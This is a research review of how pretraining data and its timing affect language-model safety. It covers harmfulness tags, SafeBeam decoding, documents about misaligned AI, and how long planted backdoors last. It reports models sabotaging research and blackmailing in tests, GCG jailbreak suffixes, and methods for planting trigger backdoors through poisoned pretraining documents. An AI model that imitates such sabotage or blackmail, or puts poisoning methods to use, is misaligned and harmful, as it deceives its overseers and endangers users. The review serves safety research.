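| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
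| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these plus a harmfulness tag, with SafeBeam decoding | 8.4% |

The tag in the last row is a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. A model that learns this pattern should give the tag a probability of around 5% within a harmful passage and close to zero elsewhere, so the probability can be used as a continuous warning signal.

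SafeBeam uses that signal while the model writes. It is a variant of beam search, which keeps several partial answers in parallel. At every step, the algorithm

1. extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens,
2. computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extended answer,
3. discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, and
4. keeps the most likely of those that remain.

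Suppose there is room for two partial answers, and the four candidates, from most to least likely, have tag probabilities of 4%, 0.1%, 3% and 0.2%. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. SafeBeam drops the first and third, which have the highest tag probabilities, and continues with the second and fourth. Because it only compares candidates with each other, it always keeps half and discards half, even when all of them are harmless or all are harmful. How well it works depends on whether the model has learned to rank continuations by risk.

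In the same study, a model that learned the tag in pretraining had an attack success rate of about 8% after GSM8K, compared with about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and saw the tag only in instruction tuning. This comparison overstates the advantage of pretraining, because the first model also seems to have had the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which alone brought the rate down to 20.0%. The tag therefore accounts for a drop of about 12 points in pretraining and about 9 in instruction tuning. The relative difference is larger, since the tag cut the rate by more than half in pretraining and by less than a quarter in instruction tuning.

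In their Outer Onion Hypothesis, Maini and colleagues propose that post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour, but that risks the model absorbed early in pretraining are much harder to remove. Their main experiments couldn't test this claim about timing because every data intervention began with the first token.

### Four start times

Sam and colleagues, most of whom also wrote that paper, reused its datasets to test different starting points for the safety material. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three models switched from text rated safe to the altered mixture, which contains the safety material, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth, labelled 100%, never switched. They ran one version of the experiment with the harmfulness tag and another with only the rewritten pages and refusal material.

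| Start time | Safe-only text first (tokens) | Altered mixture afterwards (tokens) | Average on seven ability tests | Factual questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 600 billion | none | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The researchers tested each model at three points. They first gave the base model the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. After instruction tuning, which again included safety examples, they tested it on four standard sets of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K for one pass through the data and tested it again. At each point they compared SafeBeam with ordinary top-k sampling, in which the model randomly picks each token from the ten most likely, weighted by probability.

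| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The safe-only model was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. Two of the four conditions repeat set-ups from the earlier paper, whose results give a rough idea of scale. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate there was 20.0% for the comparable model trained with safety material from the start and 43.8% for the one trained on safe text only.

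Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may develop more durable safety behaviour if it is first trained on general, harmless text. They compare this to teaching children language and arithmetic before teaching them about wars and tragedies. They also considered that very early interventions might constrain a model before it had learned the basic structure of language.

A general difference in compliance may explain part of the pattern. Under ordinary sampling, models whose safety material started earlier answered slightly more harmless requests. If the 0% model is more compliant in general, it will also answer a few more harmful requests, without being any worse at telling them apart from harmless ones. But the difference on harmless requests was small, and it can't explain why the safe-only model was the least safe.

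### The failure of safe-only training

The safe-only results fit the earlier evidence that a model without toxic text in its pretraining can be harder to detoxify. Maini and colleagues similarly explain their result by arguing that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Li, Tang and colleagues add in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model may combine harmless knowledge and abilities into harmful behaviour, so cleaning the data can't remove every risk. Their method inserts short safety reflections into pretraining text at regular intervals.

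A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the pattern. The 60% and 100% models were almost equally poor at factual questions, yet the 60% model was among the safest base models and the 100% model was the least safe. Whatever made the 60% model safer came from the altered data mixture in the last part of its training.

Sam and colleagues equate the 100% condition with filtering out all unsafe content and cite *Deep Ignorance* as an example. But *Deep Ignorance* removed only hazardous biology content, and it measured knowledge, not compliance with harmful requests.

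### Separating amount from timing

The 60% model was trained on 240 billion tokens of the altered mixture, 40% as many as the 0% model. Those totals include ordinary pages, code and mathematics as well as safety material, but the amount of safety material should shrink in roughly the same proportion.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this difference but reply that the effects are not monotonic. If more safety material were always better, the 0% model should have been the safest under ordinary sampling, but it usually was not.

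This reply rules out one simple account, that safety rises steadily with the amount of safety material regardless of timing. But there can be an optimal amount, as there was for the 4chan text. Perhaps 240 or 480 billion tokens of the altered mixture similarly work better than 600 billion, wherever they fall in the run.

The reply also doesn't cover the results that favor an early start. SafeBeam worked best on ordinary harmful requests when the tag was present from the beginning, and earlier starts made safe and harmful text easier to separate inside the model. The amount of training with the tag could explain both results by itself, because the 0% model had the most.

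Another limit of the design is that no model received safety material early and then stopped receiving it. The 0%, 20% and 60% models all trained on the altered mixture for their last 240 billion tokens, and differed in what came before. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effects of early safety material survive a long stretch of other training, or whether more recent material has a stronger effect.

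A researcher could isolate timing by keeping the amount of the altered mixture at 240 billion tokens and placing it at the start, in the middle or at the end of the run. Training just one extra model would take less compute. That model would draw 40% of every batch from the altered mixture and the rest from safe-only text, so it would train on as much safety material as the 60% model, but starting from the first token. If the 60% model were still safer, the concentration or position of the material would matter as well as its amount.

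### The first contact with harmful topics

The start time also determines when the model is first trained on harmful topics in any quantity. Before the switch, the training data contains only text rated safe. Afterwards it includes rewritten text about violence, fraud and racism and, in the version with tags, harmful text marked as such. A benefit of waiting until 20% could therefore come from delaying the safety material or from delaying the harmful topics it covers.

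This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. Before their late starts, Korbak and colleagues trained on unmarked text that included toxic sentences, and the delay did harm. Sam and colleagues first trained on text that a classifier had rated safe, and a delay often helped. The results are compatible if early training on raw harmful text leaves a habit that later training must overcome, while early training on clean text does not. However, the studies also differ in model size, method and measure, so we can't confidently attribute the difference in results to the early text.

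For a developer, whether the early data is cleaned matters more than the exact percentage. Nothing in the results of Sam and colleagues supports training on ordinary web text for the first 20% of a run and adding safety material later. Their delayed starts require a cleaned corpus from the first token, so someone must score the pages in advance. A model trained on raw web text for the first 20% and the altered mixture for the remaining 80% would test the more common situation. Comparing it with their 20% model would show how much the clean opening contributes.

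Delaying the safety material also lowered the average score on the ability tests, from 37.2% with a start at 0% of pretraining to 35.6% with a start at 60%. TriviaQA accounts for more than half of that drop. Rewritten pages keep facts that a safe-only corpus leaves out, so the model probably sees fewer of those facts when the safe-only phase is longer.

### What the linear probes measure

To see how the start time affects a model's internal representations, Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at the last token of each text. They trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts and tested it on others. They measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe text higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

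Starting safety material earlier in pretraining gave higher scores. The effect was slight in models without the tag and much stronger in models with it, and it was clearest in the final layer.

The result with the tag is close to what the model is directly trained to do. The model has to predict the tag in unsafe text and never in safe text, and it makes its predictions from the final layer, so that layer must carry information about whether the text is unsafe. The probe's labels also came from the same kind of safety score that decided where the tag went. A high AUC shows that the model has learned the tag well, and an earlier start gives it more examples to learn from.

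The slight effect without the tag is the better evidence that safety material changes how a model represents harm in general. Even without the tag, the 0% models separated safe and harmful text best, but the 20% and 60% models were usually safer under ordinary sampling. The start time may therefore affect recognition and refusal differently. SafeBeam acts directly on the model's estimate of harm, which narrows the gap between recognition and refusal and would explain why it benefits from an early start.

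### Adversarial suffixes

The results for adversarial suffixes fit that explanation less well. For each model, the researchers ran 500 steps of GCG to find a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to how often the attack worked. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were considerably more robust than those that started at 0% or 100%.

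SafeBeam gave the 0% model the best protection against plain harmful requests, but not against optimised ones. Sam and colleagues call the finding surprising. One untested explanation is that an attack on the 0% model also happens to lower its tag probability, because that model links the tag more closely to the rest of its behaviour.

The comparison with the 100% model is less informative. The tag was absent from that model's pretraining data, so its tag probabilities carry little information about harm, and using them to discard half the candidates is nearly arbitrary. Its weakness under SafeBeam shows that the method needs a model trained on the tag, but isn't evidence about when that training should start.

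The attack was also not designed to defeat SafeBeam. It searched for suffixes that make "Sure" more likely, but its objective had no term for keeping the tag's probability low. An attacker who knew about the decoding method could add one. The 20% and 60% models might be less robust to such an attack, and the ranking of the start times could change.

### Two versions of the recommendation

The summary of the paper's first version favoured earlier starts. The February 2026 revision recommends an early start for models that will use SafeBeam, and delaying the start until 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining for models that will use ordinary sampling. Yet its conclusion still describes the clearest result as better robustness after benign fine-tuning when safety material starts at 0% or 20%.

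Both versions of the paper support starting at 20%, but their recommendations seem further apart than they are because 20% is early compared with 60% and late compared with 0%. They differ on whether 0% or 60% is the next best choice, and for ordinary sampling the answer depends on the test. Results for the base and instruction-tuned models favour a start in the middle of the run. After training on GSM8K, the revised paper describes 20% as the strongest start in one place and groups 0% with 20% in another.

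For most developers, the test after further fine-tuning is probably the most relevant, since users often train released models on their own data. Its results give some support for starting 20% of the way through pretraining and little for starting at 60%. But if a summary's conclusion can reverse between versions of the same paper, the differences among the three start times are probably too small or too irregular to support a precise recommendation.

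### One trained model per condition

All the answers for each condition come from a single pretrained model, so we can't determine from repeated sampling how large the differences among start times really are. For ordinary sampling, the researchers drew five sets of answers from each model, and the error bands in their charts show how much the attack success rate varied among those sets. The SafeBeam results have no error bands because SafeBeam always produces the same answer.

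Two pretraining runs with identical settings can produce different models, because they begin from different random parameters and may read the documents in a different order. Let σ<sub>run</sub> be the standard deviation of the attack success rate among such runs, and σ<sub>sample</sub> the standard deviation among repeated samples from one model. With one run per condition and five samples from each, the standard error of the difference between two start times is

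√(2σ<sub>run</sub>² + 2σ<sub>sample</sub>²/5).

More samples shrink the second term but not the first. Suppose, for illustration, that σ<sub>run</sub> is 3 percentage points and σ<sub>sample</sub> is 1. The true standard error is then about 4.3 points, but an estimate based only on the samples would be about 0.6. A 4-point difference between two start times would look highly significant even though it could easily be chance. The real value of σ<sub>run</sub> for these models is unknown.

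The pattern across start times is also weaker evidence than it appears. If timing made no difference among the three models that received safety material, one of the two delayed models would still come out safest two times in three. The same order appeared after instruction tuning and after training on GSM8K, but this adds only a little evidence because those models were built from the same base models and share their peculiarities.

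The poor result for safe-only training is better supported than the other findings, because Maini and colleagues also found that safe-only pretraining left a model less safe than pretraining with added safety material. The advantage of an early start under SafeBeam could plausibly come from more practice with the tag, but that would be an effect of amount as much as timing. The advantage of 20% over 0% under ordinary sampling has neither a corroborating result nor a plausible mechanism to support it.

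*Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a proposal by other researchers on the research-funding site Manifund, already cites the finding as evidence that the effects of such interventions depend on timing. Each pretraining run took 32 H100 chips six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours. Repeating the 0% and 20% runs once each would take about 10,000 chip-hours and give a first idea of whether results differ more between the two start times than between identical runs.

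## Do texts about misbehaving AI have more effect late in pretraining?

Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate of base models most when they came at the very end of training. After post-training, a model that had received such documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than a model that had received none, while a model that had received them late still chose it more often. But the models that received the documents late also received far fewer of them, and the model for each condition was trained only once.

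### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The experiment tests whether an assistant can learn to misbehave from pretraining texts about AI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what many kinds of speakers and characters will do next, including the AI systems described in science fiction, news stories and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Later, a developer instructs the model to answer as an AI assistant. If most texts about AI show it lying or seizing control, the model may predict that the assistant will lie too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

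In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report behaviour that fits the idea. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They infer that where safety training gives too little guidance, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI. The test shows that the character's name matters, but not that the fallback behaviour comes from science fiction.

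### Documents written to match the tests

Tice and colleagues based their documents and their tests on the same scenarios. They gave a language model articles, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety and had it write 2,671 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's current values. For every scenario, other models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other, and the text explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

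Another 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they serve as a held-out set. All scores are averages over eight versions of the prompt, with the two options in both orders.

The main comparison involves four models. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI" to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which were aligned for one model and misaligned for the other.

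Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 31% on the main set and from 40% to 22% on the held-out set. Aligned documents lowered the rates much more, to 9% and 6%. Misaligned documents raised the main rate only to 51% and left the held-out rate at 40%. So the ordinary web text did contribute to misaligned answers, but adding good examples reduced them more than removing bad ones did.

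### Three positions

To study timing, the researchers added synthetic documents to the unfiltered model's training only after pretraining had ended. In one version, they spread 500 million tokens of these documents through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the other, they left midtraining unchanged and then trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. The researchers call this the final 1% of training, although a billion tokens is closer to 0.2% of the total.

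The table gives misalignment rates in percent. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Adding a system prompt that described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless lowered every rate on the main set but did not change the order of the three positions.

| Documents added | Position | Base model: main set | Base model: held-out set | Post-trained: main set | Post-trained: held-out set |
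|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| None, AI texts filtered out | – | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned AI | Final billion tokens | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
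| Aligned AI | Final billion tokens | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In the base models, both kinds of document had a larger effect the later training on them began. The late misaligned documents also changed answers to held-out questions, which they had not been written for. On these questions, the final-billion model chose the misaligned action 28 percentage points more often than the baseline.

This happened even though the late models received far fewer documents, about 250 for every question in the main set, compared with some 2,800 for the models that received documents throughout. If only the number of documents mattered, the result would have been the opposite.

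The experiment tests what early documents add to the effect of late ones. The models labelled "throughout" went through the same midtraining as the midtraining-only models, with the same documents in it, but had already trained on 5 billion tokens of similar documents. For misaligned documents, this early exposure seems to have reduced the effect, since the base rate was 51% with the early documents and 67% without them. One possible reason is that a model adjusts its parameters less in response to text it already predicts well, and after 5 billion tokens these stories were probably easy to predict. Nobody has tested this explanation. No model received the documents early and then went through midtraining without them, so the results don't show whether early documents have more effect than late ones, or how long the effect of early documents lasts by itself.

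The two late positions are better matched because both used the same 500 million tokens of documents, and in both the learning rate rose to the same peak and then fell to zero along the same type of curve. With a typical weight decay, the documents would also have almost the same total weight in AdamW's sum of updates. However, the documents made up 1% of the tokens in midtraining and half of the final billion, and the amount of other text that followed a typical document also differed. Either difference could explain why the final billion tokens changed the rates more.

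### The reversal after post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The model with misaligned documents throughout finished 8 points below the baseline on the main set and 10 points below it on the held-out set. Both models with late misaligned documents finished about 10 points above the baseline.

Of the three models trained on misaligned documents, the one that saw them throughout finished with the lowest rate because it entered post-training with the lowest rate. Post-training lowered its rate by 24 points, compared with 23 in the midtraining-only model, 28 in the final-billion model and 10 in the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, and they cite the finding that models pretrained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify. If that were the reason,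 post-training should have lowered the rate more in the early-exposed model than in the late ones. Misaligned documents may well make post-training more effective, but they seem to do so wherever they appear.

Tice and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens. In the early-exposed model, the misalignment rate dropped substantially over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers could not explain the drop and found no obvious mistake in their set-up.

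The test's format may have contributed to the difference. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so scores from before that stage partly reflect how a model handles an unfamiliar format. But the midtraining-only model trained on the same questions and finished at 67%, so practice with the format can't account for the whole difference.

The format could also inflate the baseline's score. A model that always picks the first option will score exactly 50%, because each question appears in both orders. If a model answers a share b of the questions by position, and picks the misaligned action at rate m on the rest, its measured rate is

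0.5b + (1 − b)m.

The unfiltered baseline had the strongest preference for one answer position of any model in the study, both before and after post-training. If it answered a fifth of the questions by position, its rate on the others would be about 31% instead of 35%. Its gap to the early-exposed model would then shrink by about half, assuming that model had no such preference. So part of the reversal may come from the baseline's preference for one position.

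The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, with little about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues use this to explain why the models trained on aligned documents got worse in post-training, most of all the midtraining-only model, which went from 6.0% to 24.2%. But it also makes their account of the reversal less convincing, because it is hard to see how post-training could target a behaviour that its examples hardly mention. Perhaps post-training made the assistant character more agreeable in general.

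Chance is harder to rule out, because the baseline and both late models share one pretraining run, while the early-exposed model comes from another, with its data in a different order. The standard errors of one or two points reflect only differences between prompts. If the second run happened to produce an unusually well-behaved model, that model would score low on both question sets and under every system prompt, as the early-exposed model did.

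The lasting harm from late documents has somewhat better support than the reversal, because it has appeared with two sets of documents instead of one. In an early draft of the study, the team used a smaller collection of misaligned documents and added them only during midtraining. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the baseline.

### Further training

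Tice and colleagues also trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. In an early draft, they had reported that some models drifted back towards their base rates, but they withdrew that finding after a longer run with a slightly different mixture.

But no type of pretraining consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the four main models on risky medical, financial or sporting advice, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents throughout.

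### Objections to the early draft

One reader of the draft asked whether the lasting benefit of aligned documents came from their position or their content. The reader thought it about as likely as not that the same documents would have an equally lasting effect if the model received them after pretraining. Later experiments partly answer this. After post-training, adding documents only in the final billion tokens worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% and 13.2%, where lower is better), and used an eleventh of the material. Adding them only in midtraining did clearly worse, at 24.2%, so the benefit doesn't simply grow or shrink the later the documents appear.

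The same reader suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The held-out questions only partly address this concern, because they have the same format and cover the same type of risk. The researchers also tried fiction, including 881 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the matched documents. The researchers point out that most of the text in novels is about plot and scenery, but the fiction's lower similarity to the test questions would explain the result equally well.

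Another reader warned that filtering out discussion of AI could backfire. A model trained without texts about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, might still discover it in later training. Without the context to treat reward hacking as a minor fault in the scoring, the model might become more misaligned. The team replied that it did not recommend filtering and preferred to add good examples.

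A more basic objection was that the worst kind of misalignment doesn't depend on training texts about it. On this view, a capable system with its own goals would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and training it on stories about well-behaved AI would mainly hide the early signs of misalignment. Two-option questions put to a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle whether this view is right.

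### Value documents in developers' midtraining

AI developers began using the method in 2026, generally placing the documents at a single point in training. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model received 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another received the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third received neither. All three copies were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but received no safety training.

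On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three averages were indistinguishable. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the misaligned documents gave the best result. OpenAI suggests that either type of document may make misalignment a more prominent subject for the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. The misaligned documents sometimes helped even though they came late, which bears on the reversal because it means early exposure may not be necessary for that benefit.

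Anthropic had better results than OpenAI with different material. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's documents explain principles as well as describing choices.

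Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closer to comparing different points in training. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the character they wanted it to have, and it improved on most of their safety tests. They had already spent weeks on attempts that failed and often damaged the model's abilities. They suspect that it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat, but they also changed several other things and did not test this change separately.

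Midtraining on texts about misbehaving AI can also limit the effect of later harmful fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context marked by a newly invented token. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in response to 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no such documents. The method did not work reliably at two other model sizes, and a plain instruction in the fine-tuning prompts worked at least as well.

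Several of these results depend on what happens after midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign ships' crews either by a fair set of rules or by lowest cost. After 190 million tokens of documents about the rules, and fine-tuning on cases where the rules and the lowest cost led to the same choice, one model followed the rules in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour low cost reduced that rate to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the rules about as often in conversation. The number of midtraining tokens, which the researchers varied up to a billion, mattered less than the content of the fine-tuning examples.

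Geodesic Research, which led the original study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when a model goes through a developer's full post-training.

### The same reflections, early or late

None of this shows whether the same documents would work better earlier. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added texts about compassion for animals to a finished base model. It says that material that comes last may be more prominent in the model's memory, but that the same material might have a larger effect if it were spread through pretraining.

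Minder and colleagues compared adding the same reflections throughout pretraining with adding them only in its last phase. The reflections are short first-person comments on an AI's values, inserted into about a tenth of the documents. After identical post-training, the model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 19 points less often than the model that got them only late, and it followed the written values more closely. Late reflections worked at least as well against adversarial prompts.

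This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues' base-model results, but Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training. At that point, Tice and colleagues' models also had the lowest rate when aligned documents were included throughout pretraining, though with far more material. Both studies' findings may therefore be consistent with late documents having the stronger immediate effect and early ones combining better with post-training.

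However, the early advantage was only about 4 points on the dilemmas in models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 points in models of 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. It also depended on post-training answers written in the same voice as the reflections. In the smaller models, third-person reflections hardly improved how well the model followed the written values. The documents of Tice and colleagues mostly describe AI systems from the outside, so the early advantage may not extend to them.

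## Do harmful examples planted early fade by the end of training?

A model can forget specific facts and passages by the end of pretraining if it sees them only in the first quarter. Hidden trigger behaviours fade slowly under further clean pretraining, and some survive post-training almost intact. No model in the studies of AI stories and reflections saw those documents only early in training. Planted examples make it easier to test whether the effects of early exposure last, because researchers know exactly what they added, how much and where.

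Ordinary testing seldom reveals a hidden trigger behaviour, or backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### The number of planted documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in the training data. With 250 documents, but not with 100, the planted trigger produced gibberish at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the tokens.

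This suggests that the clean text between planted documents does little to weaken what the model has learned from them. In the largest model, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one planted document from the next, compared with about 50 million in the smallest. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some forgetting. But the researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the results again depended mainly on the number of planted documents.

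Placing harmful documents at random throughout training can't show whether the effects of early ones fade, because about a tenth of the documents arrive in the last tenth of training, where they can reinforce what the model learned from earlier ones.

### Planting at different points

Souly and colleagues tested whether it matters when in training a model sees planted examples. They took checkpoints (saved copies) of Pythia-6.9B, an open model pretrained on 143,000 batches, from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000. They then trained each checkpoint, at the same low learning rate, on up to ten batches of planted examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches were enough for a high success rate at all three checkpoints.

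The network therefore learned the rule about as easily at each stage of training. But the researchers tested the models straight after planting and did not train the two earlier copies to the end of the run. They followed only the latest copy, which received five planted batches and then clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so batches. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the rate by about the same amount.

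If that pattern held for a rule planted at batch 35,000, the last 107,000 batches would remove only about two thirds as much as the first 1,000 after planting. The rule would probably fade more than this, because the clean batches in the experiment came at the lowest learning rate of the run, and a rule planted earlier would go through much higher rates. In other tests, models that all started near 100% on the planted behaviour lost it at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed planted and clean examples.

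The clean training also made the rule more specific. Right after planting, a similar but incorrect trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. This mostly stopped during further clean training, while the correct trigger lost its effect only slowly.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied when harmless planted text appeared over a whole pretraining run. The text consisted of book passages, biographies and test questions, some repeated up to 256 times. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Four models received the planted text during only one quarter of training, and two received it during only one half.

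The final model could not reproduce text planted in the first quarter of training. Earlier checkpoints showed that a model could learn such text and then forget it once the repetitions stopped. Text planted in the last quarter was easier to extract than the same text spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early. They also note that their tests give only a lower bound on memorization, so a biography that the model can no longer complete may still have left some trace.

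In this study, unlike in the trigger experiments, a larger corpus weakened memorization. Models with 8 billion parameters retained the planted text less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. One likely reason is that all 250 planted documents in the trigger experiments teach the same rule, whereas each biography contains separate facts that only its own copies reinforce.

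Souly and colleagues also varied the order of the data when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The planted examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and an equal number of examples taught it to refuse when the trigger was absent. They placed both kinds at the start, placed both at the end, or mixed them with harmless instructions throughout.

| Position of planted examples | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
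|---|---|---|
| Start | mostly ineffective | mostly ineffective |
| End | effective with about 100 or more | ineffective |
| Throughout | most effective | most effective |

After 100,000 harmless examples, the success rate of the early-planted behaviour was close to zero. The late block of harmful examples produced the behaviour only when the learning rate stayed high, as expected from the weighted sum of updates.

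In one case, with just 20 planted examples and a constant rate, the pattern reversed, and a block at the start still had some effect at the end of fine-tuning while a block at the end had none. Souly and colleagues suggest that the harmless fine-tuning made the behaviour harder to learn, though they have no good explanation for why. Their suggestion is supported by the finding that a late block needed fewer planted examples when it followed a smaller amount of harmless data.

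### Interference

The usual explanation of forgetting is interference, in which updates for new data disturb parameters that older knowledge depends on. Suppose a model takes a small step of plain gradient descent on document y. The loss on a planted example x then changes by about

−η g<sub>x</sub> · g<sub>y</sub>,

where η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient of the loss on that text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on y also improves the model's prediction of x. If they point in opposing directions, the model starts to forget x. If they are perpendicular, almost nothing happens to x.

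A rare trigger phrase may fall into this last case. Ordinary documents don't contain it, so training on them may seldom change the parameters that detect it. Later training has many more chances to change a general tendency, such as agreeing to requests, because that tendency depends on parameters involved in many conversations.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give some evidence for this account. They trained small models on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, or on stories with random strings of tokens attached. They tried to remove the memorised text by switching off the neurons that seemed to store it. This damaged the model's general language ability less when the memorised text was random than when it was a natural story. Ordinary text seems to share more of its storage with general language skills than strange text does.

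The researchers also designed a training method that reserves certain neurons for each repeated document by switching them off for other documents. These neurons were protected from interference and collected much of the memorised content. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

A trigger can take a separate route through a network even when nobody designs that route. Developers of the English-French model family *Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless triggers in pretraining that switch the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines the 8-billion-parameter model, in which the French trigger works 98.9% of the time. Through much of the middle of the network, linear probes trained to recognise French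 classified the triggered text as English, yet disrupting the trigger's signal there stopped the switch. The signal looked like ordinary French only in the last layer.

This separation protects the trigger less than it seems to. The trigger may have its own route, but the behaviour it sets off uses the same final layer as normal French. Later training that changes that behaviour could therefore disable the trigger even if the trigger never appears in the training data. This may be how training on harmless instructions removed the compliance planted early in Llama, since it changed how the model answers requests in general.

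Weight decay also shrinks parameters whether or not new data uses them. In the hypothetical 600-billion-token run described earlier, weight decay alone would shrink an update made a quarter of the way through to about 3% of its original size by the end. Post-training is much shorter and usually has a lower learning rate, so a behaviour that would fade during pretraining could still survive post-training.

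### Survival through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether behaviours planted in pretraining last through post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted at random positions, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Survived post-training? |
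|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | yes | yes, especially in larger models |
| Favouring one product or false fact over another | no | yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no measurable increase |

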